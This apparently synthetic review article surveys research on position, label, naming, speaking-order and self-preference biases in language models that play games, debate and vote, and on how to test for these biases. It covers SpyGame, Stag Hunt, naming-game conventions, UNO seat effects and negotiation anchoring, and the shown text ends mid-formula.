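# Position, Order and Self-Preference Biases When Language Models Play and Debate Each Other

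## How language models play and debate, and what counts as a bias

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Researchers now routinely have several models play chess and poker against each other, haggle over prices, argue about exam questions and vote. The result should depend on the quality of the moves and arguments, but it can also depend on who spoke first, whose name was at the top of a list, or whether a model was reading its own words. *Position bias* is the tendency to choose or credit an item because of where it appears rather than its content. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants.

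These tendencies matter more than they did a few years ago because games are now used to grade models. The best models score close to the maximum on many fixed exams, so some leaderboards instead rank models by their results against each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these leaderboards, Kaggle Game Arena. If one seat gives an advantage and a careless schedule assigns it to some models more often than others, those models will rank higher than they should.

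Practical uses raise the same worry. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies in which models debate, including systems for diagnosing patients, spotting phishing emails and finding flaws in software. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) covers auctions, price negotiations and the board game Diplomacy. These research settings are poor evidence of how many companies let models bargain or vote on real business. But a company that does so has to build the same kind of prompts, and a bad price then costs somebody money.

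### How a game becomes text

An *agent* is a language model that has a role and acts or speaks repeatedly in a game, market or debate. It interacts with the game only through software called a *harness*. On each turn, the harness writes a prompt that describes the current situation, sends it to the model, reads a move from the reply, checks that the move is legal and updates the game. Then it writes a prompt for the next player.

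*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) includes a complete example prompt from Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. The prompt gives the model's player number (0), its card (a Jack), the betting so far (one check) and the size of the pot (two chips), then lists the available actions as 0 for check and 1 for bet. The model must write out its reasoning and then return one number in a fixed format, and the harness passes that number to the game engine.

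Harnesses differ in how much help they give the model. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) puts the rules in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The user's message then gives the board and the legal options, and the model must copy one option word for word. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets the model request the board or a list of legal moves before it moves, and returns an error message if the move is illegal. The chess harness of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues provides no list of legal moves. A list could introduce order bias, because the model may favor options by their position in it. Omitting the list removes that possible source of bias, but the game then also tests whether the model knows the rules.

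In the usual set-up, a model has nothing from earlier turns except what the harness sends it again. An agent therefore knows the history of a game or debate, including its own moves, only from text that someone has put in a particular order.

The running example from here on is a simplified variant of SpyGame, the word game that *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) uses as a test bed. Four players each receive a secret word. Three get "violin" and the fourth, the spy, gets "cello", and each player sees only its own word. The players take turns describing their word in one sentence, without naming it or repeating an earlier clue. Then all four vote at the same time for the player they suspect, and nobody may vote for itself. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and ties are broken at random. The other players win if the spy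 is voted out, and the spy wins if it is one of the last two players.

The game needs a referee when it is played in text. In a similar four-player version in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (Wei, Chen and Xu, 2025), a program explains the rules, hands out the words, sends back any description that breaks the rules, passes the accepted ones to all players and counts the votes. The third player to speak therefore receives a prompt with the rules, its own word and two descriptions. When it votes, its prompt contains all four descriptions and a list of three names.

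### How a debate runs and ends

A debate uses the same loop, with arguments in place of moves. Several agents answer the same question and give their reasons. They then read each other's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds.

In a *sequential debate*, the agents speak one after another, and each reads everything said so far. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) uses a typical protocol in which three agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, making twelve contributions in all. Only the opening speaker's first answer is independent, because every later contribution comes from an agent that has already read another agent's view.

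In a *simultaneous debate*, all agents answer each round without seeing one another's answers from that round. The harness collects every answer, then copies them all into each agent's prompt for the next round. It has to paste them in some order, so order can still affect the debate.

Motger and colleagues extracted 151 debate designs from the 141 studies they reviewed. Of these designs, 42.4% are sequential, 47.0% are simultaneous, and 8.0% alternate between the two. They found that researchers who use sequential debate rarely treat speaker order as something to control.

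Debates mostly end in one of two ways. Under a *majority vote*, the answer that most agents give in the last round wins. Motger and colleagues found this rule in 46.4% of the 97 designs that specify how the final answer is chosen. Under a *judge*, a model that isn't a player scores the answers or decides who won. A judge makes the final decision in 39.1% of all 151 designs. Some designs continue until all agents agree, or average the answers when they are numbers.

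When a single judge decides the debates, that judge's biases can affect every result. When several agents vote instead, their biases might cancel out if they differed. But in 81.5% of the designs, all the agents in a debate run on the same underlying model, so they probably share the same biases.

### Four sources of an uneven result

Suppose the agent called Player 1 loses far more often than the others over many rounds of the word game. It may be a weak player, but four other causes could produce the same record, and each needs a different remedy.

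**Structural advantage** is the edge that the rules of a game give to a seat, turn or role, whoever holds it. One can often calculate it without running a model. In a four-player game with one spy, if everyone votes at random, the spy survives the first vote with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 2/3, so it wins half its games, and a given player on the other side also wins half. If the game ends after a single vote, as it does in Wei and colleagues' version, a spy among random voters wins three games in four. The six-player version in *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) requires the spy to survive four votes, which lowers its chance to one in three, although another rule raises it by awarding the spy the game after three tied votes in a row. Structural advantage is not a bias, but it will mislead anyone who compares an agent that mostly played the spy with one that mostly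 did not.

**Presentation order** is the order in which a prompt lists options, names or answers when its content is otherwise the same. In the word game, its effect can be isolated at the vote, after all four players have given their descriptions. Player 1's prompt ends with a choice between Player 2, Player 3 and Player 4. A second version of the prompt can list them as Player 4, Player 2 and Player 3 without changing any evidence about who holds "cello". If Player 1 votes for Player 2 more often when that name comes first, this is a simple example of position bias.

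**Speaking order** is the order in which agents take turns. Researchers can study it by moving Player 1 from the first turn to the last. This requires a new game, not just a new prompt, because the other players now speak without having read Player 1's description, while Player 1 has read three descriptions and must avoid their clues. Xu and colleagues stress that changing the speaking order changes what later players write, unlike rearranging a finished text, which leaves its content the same.

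Speaking order is hard to classify as a bias. Some of its effect is structural, since a spy who speaks last can work out what the others hold and blend in, which would help any competent player. Some of it may be bias, if voters suspect the first speaker just for speaking first. One way to partly separate the two is to keep the four descriptions fixed and shuffle only the order in which voters read them. Any change in the votes then comes from the voters, because the descriptions are the same.

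**Identity** concerns whose words the voter is judging. A voter shows *identity bias* when it weighs an answer differently because the answer is labeled "yours" or "a peer's". For example, it might trust the sentence "It has four strings and rests under the chin" more when told the sentence is its own earlier description than when told it is Player 3's, or the reverse. *Self-preference* needs no label, because a voter might judge a description more leniently when a copy of itself wrote it. When the leniency extends to players made by the same company, it is called *same-provider preference*. Both preferences are harder to isolate than identity bias. Changing a label leaves the sentence as it was, but a different author writes a different sentence, perhaps a better one, so the experimenter needs a separate measure of quality before calling the preference a bias.

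In an ordinary run, Player 1 speaks first, is listed first on the other players' ballots and, unless someone rotates the seats, is the same model every time.

### Changing one thing at a time

The test for a bias follows from these examples: change only the feature that should not matter, hold the rest fixed and compare how often each outcome occurs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, state it formally for single decisions such as a loan or a job application. Let *x* be a case, *f*(*x*) the model's decision, and *O* an operation that alters only irrelevant features of the case. A model free of the bias satisfies

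*f*(*x*) = *f*(*O*(*x*))

for every such operation. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the two decisions differ. A *swap test*, which puts the same comparison to a judge twice with the candidates in opposite order, is this test applied to presentation order.

The flip rate measures how often votes change, but not which positions they move to. If reshuffling the names changes ten votes in a hundred and all ten go to whoever is now at the top of the list, the model favours the top position. If the ten votes are spread evenly across positions, the changes look more like noise.

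Whole games cannot be compared pair by pair, because two runs diverge after the first sentence that differs. The test instead takes the share of games in which Player 2 leaves when it is listed first and subtracts the share when it is listed last. For speaking order, as Xu and colleagues point out, this kind of comparison measures a total effect, which includes every change in the conversation that the new order causes. The test can show that an effect exists, but calling it a bias also requires an argument that a sound player would not have responded to the listing or speaking order in that way.

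An experimenter can try every arrangement of a small list. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does this in its evaluation, using both orders of a pair of answers shown to a judge and all 24 orders of a question's four options. Games can have many more arrangements. The word game has 24 speaking orders, and each of the four voters can receive its three names in 6 orders, so one vote on one pair of words has 24 × 6⁴ = 31,104 arrangements, and experimenters have to sample from them.

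A single game can't show bias, because someone is voted out first in every game. If the vote were fair and the players equally suspect, Player 1 would still go out first in a quarter of games. Over 100 games, chance alone would put that count between about 17 and 33 in 95% of such series, so a bias that raised the rate from 25% to 30% could easily go unnoticed. Over 1,000 games the range is roughly 223 to 277, and the 300 first exits expected at a 30% rate would fall outside it.

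Language models add chance to the games they play because they normally pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a different vote on a second run. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness, but Basu and Chakraborty still allowed for noise at a temperature of 0.1 or below. They built 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and counted an effect as a bias only if it flipped more than 5% of decisions. They also replaced random words in the same stretch of text to check whether the suspected feature changed decisions more than any small edit would.

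*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) used a shuffle test in studying whether an irrelevant persona in the prompt changes the code that a model writes. To apply the test to the word game, a researcher would record who left each game and where that player's name stood, then shuffle the outcomes among the positions a thousand times and recompute the gap between positions each time. If the shuffled records often show a gap as large as the real one, the real gap needs no explanation beyond chance. The test guards against misreading raw comparisons, in which the groups with the fewest observations tend to show the widest spread by luck.

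Although Eren and colleagues analysed 30.73 million programs, they ran each exact prompt only once, so they could not tell how much the output would have varied with the prompt unchanged. They name repeated runs as the next step. But even a hundred votes on one transcript measure only a model's behaviour on that transcript. A sound experiment on the word game therefore needs many runs of each arrangement and many pairs of words.

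## The order of options, names and labels in the prompt

*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* removes the evidence from SpyGame to test whether voters respond to anything else. In its control runs, every player outputs a row of dots instead of describing its word. The descriptions are then identical, so unbiased voters would spread their votes evenly over names, speaking turns and places on the ballot.

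The votes were distributed very unevenly. The table shows the share of votes that went to each speaking turn and each of the three ballot positions. The framework's regular players run on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so these results are for models of that era.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking turn | 32.47% | 27.60% | 20.31% | 19.62% | 25% |
| Place on the ballot | 43.40% | 6.60% | 50.00% | – | 33.3% |

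The ballot effect is much larger than the other effect. The name listed in the middle received about one in fifteen votes, compared with one in three under an even split.

The figures for speaking turns reflect presentation order. Every player's message consisted of the same dots, so speaking first only put a player's line at the top of the transcript, yet that player still drew more suspicion.

A bias toward certain ballot positions can easily become a bias against certain seats if the harness always lists names in numerical order. Player 1 is then first on all three of the other players' ballots, Player 4 is last on all three, and Players 2 and 3 are each in the middle on two of three. With the shares in the table, 33% of all votes would go to Player 1, 14% to Player 2, 16% to Player 3 and 38% to Player 4. SpyGame avoids this in its main runs by shuffling both the speaking order and the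 ballot.

The players' names also affected the votes. The experimenters tried three naming schemes, and "Player 1" to "Player 4" produced the most even votes. The players voted more often for Charlie and David when the names were "Aaron One", "Barbara Two", "Charlie Three" and "David Four", and for Jack and Tom when they were "Jack", "Mary", "Alice" and "Tom". The main experiments therefore used the numbered players.

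A vote on dots probably shows these biases at their strongest, because the voters have no other information. The name effect was much smaller in Mini-Mafia, a newer game with real conversation, in which the culprit and a detective who knows the culprit's identity each try to persuade one uninformed villager. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) ran 14,000 games with ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Players called Bob won 55.96% of their games and players called Diana 53.76%, a gap of 2.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about one point between the best and worst of four names, so the real effect may be smaller. They also report a mild advantage for male names, but at 0.4 points it is smaller than its standard error.

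### Choices that should be random

In some games, a predictable choice is a mistake in itself. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a seven-player game in which two Werewolves secretly kill one player each night and a Doctor tries to protect the victim. On the first night the Werewolves know nothing about the others' roles, so their best policy is to pick a victim at random, which keeps the Doctor from guessing who it will be. An agent that relied on prompting alone clearly tended to kill Player 0, and a Doctor could exploit this by always protecting Player 0. Player 0 has the lowest number and would normally come first in any list, so the result doesn't show whether the agent preferred the label or the position.

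The same researchers asked GPT-4 to play 100 independent games of Rock-Paper-Scissors and to reason about the best strategy first. In all 100 games it correctly concluded that it should play each move with probability one third, but it then chose Rock far more often than that.

Their remedy takes the final choice away from the language model. The model sorts the game's history into facts, likely truths and likely lies, guesses each player's role, and then proposes several different actions. A separate, much smaller network picks one of them. This network is trained by reinforcement learning, playing many games against earlier versions of itself and against agents with fixed styles, and adjusting its choices towards those that win. With this network, the first-night kills were spread almost evenly across players. The trained agent still favoured one option when there was a reason to. A Doctor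 should protect itself on the first night, and the trained agent did so with probability 0.94, while the prompted agent protected someone else 38% of the time.

Without the trained network, proposing several actions barely changed the win rates. When the language model itself chose among the candidates, it won 23% of its games as a Villager and 61% as a Werewolf, compared with 22% and 61% when it proposed a single action. The full system, which includes the trained network, won 30% and 70%.

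### Labels and payoffs in two-player games

Two-player games with a small table of payoffs allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the label, the order and the payoffs independently. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, used two classic games, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, each of two hunters gets 5 points if both go for the stag and 2 if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 4. In Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

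The prompt never named the game and called the two actions only A and B. The researchers tested 16 set-ups, varying which letter came first, which letter stood for the cooperative action, and whether each player was supposed to prioritize its own points or the common total. They ran each set-up 100 times with direct answers and 100 times with *chain-of-thought* prompting, which tells a model to reason in writing before it answers.

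Each letter stands for the cooperative action in half of the set-ups. A model that ignored letters and order would therefore choose A half the time and the first-listed action half the time. Averaging the published counts over both orders separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Each cell below gives the result for Stag Hunt, then for Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | First-listed action, direct | First-listed action, after reasoning | Action A, direct | Action A, after reasoning |
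|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% / 83% | 58% / 53% | 34% / 33% | 45% / 54% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40% / 55% | 41% / 39% | 36% / 20% | 45% / 48% |
| GPT-4o | 26% / 28% | 35% / 29% | 49% / 53% | 42% / 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% / 75% | 39% / 48% | 75% / 75% | 52% / 50% |

Even the direction of the bias differs between models. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the first-listed action and never chose A when B came first. GPT-4o chose the second-listed action about three times in four and had almost no preference between the letters. GPT-4-Turbo, answering directly in Prisoner's Dilemma, favoured B in either order, choosing it 75% of the time when A came first and 85% when B did.

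When it answered directly, Llama-3-8B always chose A if A came first. If B came first, it chose A when the prompt told it to prioritise its own points and B when the prompt favoured the common total. The payoffs had almost no effect on its choices. Swapping them between the letters changed its choices by about a tenth of a percentage point in Stag Hunt and not at all in Prisoner's Dilemma.

Herr and colleagues also report a *payoff bias*, a tendency to choose the action with the largest possible gain even when another action is better. It was strongest in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. After reasoning, GPT-4o hunted the stag in 80% of its runs, although that was the right action in only half of the set-ups. GPT-4-Turbo cooperated in 69% of its Prisoner's Dilemma runs, although cooperation was right in only a quarter. Earlier researchers had interpreted such results as evidence that language models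 are cooperative. Herr and colleagues instead attribute them to a preference for large numbers, but in both games the action with the largest joint payoff is also the cooperative one, so the counts are consistent with both explanations.

In the third effect, which they call *behavioural bias*, the model's preference for a letter depends on the instruction in the prompt. In Stag Hunt, after reasoning, GPT-3.5 chose A in 17% of runs when told to put its own points first and in 72.5% when told to favour the common total, although A meant cooperation in only half the runs under each instruction.

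Accuracy here means choosing the best action given the preferences the prompt assigns to both players. It dropped when a set-up ran against a model's bias. In Stag Hunt, the gap between favourable and unfavourable set-ups was 32 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 25 for GPT-4-Turbo, 34 for GPT-4o and 28 for Llama-3-8B. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the gaps for the same models were 28, 16, 34 and 24 points, respectively. These gaps show how much the biases reduced accuracy, but they aren't independent evidence that the biases exist, because the researchers sorted the set-ups by the biases they had already measured.

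If an experiment never swaps its labels, a model's preference for one label can look like a social trait. Human players in a game like Stag Hunt mostly chose B, the cooperative action, and GPT-4o seemed to match them. When Herr and colleagues made B the selfish action, GPT-4o still mostly chose B. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in which Option A always meant defection and Option B cooperation. The cooperation rates they measured therefore include any preference a model has for either label.

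### Why order and labels matter

The explanations fall into two groups. A model may be more likely to produce particular *tokens* (the units of text it processes and generates), such as "A" or "Rock", than the alternatives. Or it may use some parts of a prompt more than others, typically the beginning and the end.

The clearest evidence for a token preference in a game comes from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Each model played a two-action game repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple readout, to estimate that strategy from the model's internal activity, then worked out the best action against it. When the best action was A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was B, they gave it a much lower probability,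 even if B was clearly the better action according to the internal estimate. Permuting the labels showed that the models favoured the letter A rather than whichever action was listed first.

Other experiments suggest that the bias comes from an option's position rather than its label. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists picked earlier options more often as the lists grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The researchers also reversed the index numbers to check for a preference for particular labels, and concluded that the order of the options was the main cause. A judge model tested in *When the Judge Acts* (2026) likewise kept favouring the first image after arbitrary codes replaced the letters. Each explanation therefore holds for some models and tasks, and GPT-3.5 preferred both the first position and the letter B.

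It is less clear why position matters. A common explanation is that *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, gives too much weight to the start and end of a prompt. That would fit the neglect of the middle name in SpyGame. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama 3.1 70B. In the fifteenth round of a game, a probe could most easily recover the opponent's first and latest moves, and had most trouble with those in the middle. But finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it to choose. *Overwhelmed by Choice* also counts against a simple explanation based on attention, because the preference for early options remained even when attention patterns varied considerably.

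Xu, Yu and colleagues attribute their agents' biases to the text used in training. Herr and colleagues offer some support by comparing Llama-3-8B before and after *instruction tuning*, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The untuned version already responded mainly to the order of the actions. Tuning weakened the biases overall but also made the model sensitive to the prompted preferences. The order effect therefore began in the earlier training, though the comparison doesn't show which texts produced it.

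### How a small preference grows in a group

A preference too weak to detect in one agent's first choice can still determine what a whole group does. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) showed this with a *naming game*. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random and shows each a list of letters in a new random order. Each agent chooses a letter, and both gain 100 points if their choices match or lose 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt contains its last five rounds but does not mention any larger group.

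Populations of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter, even though agents were not rewarded for agreement across the group. When the full alphabet was available, they settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly chose on their first move. A's position in the list can't be the reason, because the lists were shuffled.

The researchers then used a pool of ten letters without A. Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference on their first move, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others. A version with only Q and M shows how this can happen. Llama 3.1 70B behaved as follows:

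- **First choice.** Agents picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin.
- **Second choice.** Agents almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. M's overall share was still even, at 48.7%.
- **Third choice.** M's share rose to 56.3%.

Much of the asymmetry comes from agents that have failed twice. Agents that played M and then Q, without a match either time, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. If the model treated the two letters alike, it would choose Q at the same rate after failing with Q and then M, but it did so in only 45.1% of cases. As more agents play M, choosing M succeeds more often, and the group moves further towards it.

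"Unbiased" therefore means only that the agents' first choice is even. Each agent already responds unevenly to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory will miss.

A consensus on the favoured letter was also harder to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the rival letter to groups that had already agreed on one. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the consensus, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

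Critics objected that the models might just be replaying naming games from their training data. The experimenters answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a committed minority would not overturn a scripted outcome. That is a good argument against a fixed script, but training could still have produced the uneven responses.

Group size matters a great deal. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used those probabilities to simulate populations, including ones far too large to run with a live model. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

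Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed an initial preference, and sometimes created one where there was none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Given "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies.

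A few lucky matches at the start can settle the outcome in a small group, but in a large group that luck averages out and the steady preference determines the result. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100% as the population grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Below that size, chance can still affect the result. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), for example, each of the three available labels was the final choice in at least one run with 24 GPT-4o agents.

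Unanimity in a large group is therefore weak evidence that its members found the better option. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that agreement on the losing word can also be stable. Large populations that start from the same conditions never reach that agreement.

### Newer models and reasoning before answering

Measurements from 2026 mostly show small order effects when the list is short. In *PerSo* (2026), models chose between two persuaders presented in random order. Twelve of the 15 models picked the first persuader in 45% to 58% of cases. The other three, Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models (V3.1 and V3.2), picked the second in 60% to 65.5%. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude, DeepSeek and ERNIE five options in each escalation scenario. Each position in the list received between 18% and 22% of the answers, compared with an even share of 20%.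 Those differences are statistically significant, but with nearly 30,000 answers per model, even a very small bias would be.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that most models chose each position about equally often, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early positions. The human participants showed more position bias than the models. An even split doesn't prove that order has no effect, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. It also doesn't rule out a preference for a label, like the one for the letter A in the 2026 matrix games, or the preference for early options in long lists.

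Reasoning before answering does not reliably shrink the effect. In the two-player games of 2024, it brought GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B much closer to choosing each position equally often, but it barely helped GPT-4o in Prisoner's Dilemma. It made GPT-4-Turbo worse in the same game. When the set-up ran against its biases, the model lost 4.8 percentage points of accuracy without reasoning and 27.8 with it.

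*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in four small models with and without written reasoning, with zero meaning no bias. Reasoning raised the estimate from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. *Tampered ML* (2026) found that order still affects recent Claude models that reason before they judge.

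One reason may be that the written reasoning justifies a choice the order has already influenced. Herr and colleagues print two answers to the same Stag Hunt. When B was the hare, the model called B the safer choice because it guaranteed at least 2 points. When B was the stag, the model again called B safer, even though it noted that the worst outcome was 0 points.

Sobotka and colleagues had somewhat more success when they wrote the estimate of the opponent's strategy into the prompt. This weakened the models' preference for A but did not consistently improve their scores. They also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, for the broader failure to act on its beliefs about the opponent. That failure largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

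## Moving first: turns, seats and opening offers

The first player in a card game moves before any opponent can hinder it, and a seller that names the first price sets the offer the buyer responds to. Some or all of the resulting advantage may come from the position rather than the model, so experimenters need to know how much each position helps before they judge the model playing it.

### What a seat is worth

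The simplest way to measure structural advantage is to play many games with copies of the same basic program in every seat. The copies have equal skill, so any difference in win rates beyond chance comes from the seats. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (Romano Martinez and Roberts, 2025) uses this method for UNO, a card game in which players race to empty their hands and can force the next player to draw cards or miss a turn. The programs either played random legal cards or followed fixed rules, with 10,000 games per setting. The player who moved first won most often in both two-player and three-player games.

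In the two-player game, the player in the second seat won 48.96% of the time, about one percentage point short of an even split and just outside the range that chance alone would produce in 95% of such series. Although the gap was small, the experimenters used 48.96% rather than 50% as the baseline for each language model's win rate against a random player.

The choice of baseline changed one of the four results. In their best runs, Mistral Small 24B won 52.10% of its games, Llama 3.3 70B 51.65% and Llama 3.2 1B 51.44%, all significant improvements over either baseline. Llama 3.1 8B won 50.03%, a significant improvement over the seat baseline of 48.96% but not over 50%. However, the test treats 48.96% as exact, although it is an estimate from 10,000 games. Once the margin of error in that estimate is included, the 8B model's lead is no longer significant at the usual 5% level, while the other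 three models' leads still are.

The order of the list of legal moves could also have distorted these results, because the models tended to favour the first card. Romano Martinez and Roberts therefore asked for each move several times, rotating the list so that every card appeared once in every place, and added up each card's probabilities. In the example they print, being listed first made a card less likely to be chosen. Mistral Small gave a red Skip card a probability of 63% when it was third of three and 31% when it was first. With the Skip listed first, the model would have played a green 2, but the Skip had the highest total.

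The same study tested whether a language model could help another player win a three-player game of UNO. In the baseline, players kept fixed seats. Two rule-based players in the first and second seats won 36.38% and 35.00% of games, and a random player in the third won 28.62%. The gap between the rule-based players is a seat effect, although it may depend on who sits next to whom, since UNO's penalty cards apply to the next player. The random player's win rate reflects both its seat and its poor play, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seat.

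A language model then replaced the random player and tried to help the player in the middle seat. Of the eight combinations of model and prompt, only Llama 3.3 70B with one of the two prompts raised that player's win rate significantly, from 35.00% to 35.96%. Across eight combinations, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

### What the model adds

A seat baseline shows what the rules contribute. To see how a particular model handles its turn, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, define a model's *first-mover advantage* by a subtraction:

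first-mover advantage = average result when moving first − average result when moving second

A positive number means the model does better when it moves first. The result can be a win rate or anything else one can average over games.

Twelve models played three strategy games against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The games were a tower-defence game, a card battle and a duel between teams with elemental powers. After each round, a model received the outcome and could revise its strategy.

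The rules of these games treat the invading and defending sides differently. In the card battle, the side with more characters attacks first. The invading side attacks first if the numbers are equal, and it wins if both sides wipe each other out at once. In the duel, all three invaders act before any defender in every round. The models therefore alternate between attack and defence, and each pair plays in both move orders, which Yuan and colleagues call a "dual-first" configuration. If moving first helps both models equally, the effect cancels in the combined score. The same principle is behind balancing colours in chess and replaying poker hands with the seats exchanged.

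For most models, the win rates when moving first and when moving second differed by less than about five percentage points. The three large exceptions were Gemini 2 Flash, whose win rate was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, and GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, whose win rates were 21.7 and 16.7 points higher when they moved second. The rules alone can't easily explain effects in opposite directions, because all the models played the same games against the same set of opponents.

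Each model played 360 rounds. If half were in each order, chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about ten points 95% of the time, though this range would be somewhat wider if rounds against the same opponent tend to have the same result. The small gaps may therefore be due to chance, but those for GPT-4o and Qwen-Max are hard to explain that way.

Gaps of that size can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2 Flash won 34.4% of its rounds overall and Qwen-Max won 30.5%. With equal numbers of rounds in each order, these figures imply the following win rates:

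| Model | Moving first | Moving second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 41% | 28% | 34% |
| Qwen-Max | 22% | 39% | 31% |

If both models had always moved second, Qwen-Max would have finished 11 points ahead instead of 4 points behind. The balanced schedule gives a fairer comparison, but its average doesn't show how much weaker each model is in one of the two positions.

Move order also affected how models revised their strategies. The *over-correction risk rate* is how often a model changes its strategy right after negative feedback. Moving first raised it by 14.8 points for GPT-4o and 13.8 for GPT-4.1. The *correction success rate* is how often such a change fixes a broken rule or turns a loss into a win. Moving first raised this rate by 21.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.9 for GPT-4.1 and 12.5 for Gemini 2 Flash.

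The name "over-correction" is misleading because the rate also counts useful changes. GPT-4.1 changed its strategy more often when it moved first, and its changes also worked more often. Both rates cover only the rounds that followed a failure, so they are based on fewer cases than the win rates, and even a 20-point gap may include a lot of noise.

First-mover advantage doesn't measure how much of an effect comes from the rules. If all 12 models had done better when moving first, the games might favour the first mover, and an experimenter would need a baseline like the one for UNO to find out. The measure is more useful for comparing models, because any advantage from the rules is the same for all of them.

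### Opening offers and the final price

In some negotiations, turn order matters more than which model is playing. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues had models trade two resources in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024). One player started with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other with the reverse, and whoever ended with more units in total won. When GPT-4 went second against Claude 2.1, it won 76% of the games that had a winner. When they swapped places, Claude 2.1 won 72%, so testing only one order would have made whichever model went second look like the better trader.

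The same researchers used the *ultimatum game*, whose rules clearly favour one seat. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A player that cares only about money should therefore accept any positive amount, so the proposer can keep nearly everything. Adding one turn moves this advantage to the second player, who can now reject the opening split and make a counteroffer. The first player must then accept it or get nothing.

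In the standard game, GPT-4 accepted almost any positive amount. In the version with the extra turn, the smaller its share, the less likely it was to accept the final offer, even though refusing still left it with nothing. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had memorised the right answer to the standard game, since its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. An opponent that refuses small offers reduces what the last proposer can gain, so that seat may be worth less among language models than theory predicts.

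Their third game is a price negotiation. The seller has a production cost between 20 and 40, the buyer is willing to pay at most between 60 and 80, and each knows only its own figure. The seller always makes the first offer. In 100 games between GPT-4 agents, the opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that both prices put the games in the same order. The researchers interpret this as *anchoring*, the tendency of an initial number to pull later judgements towards it.

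The agents also tended to split the difference, making each new offer close to the average of the last two. If they did so exactly, with the seller opening at *s* and the buyer countering with *b*, the offers would converge on

(*s* + 2*b*) / 3

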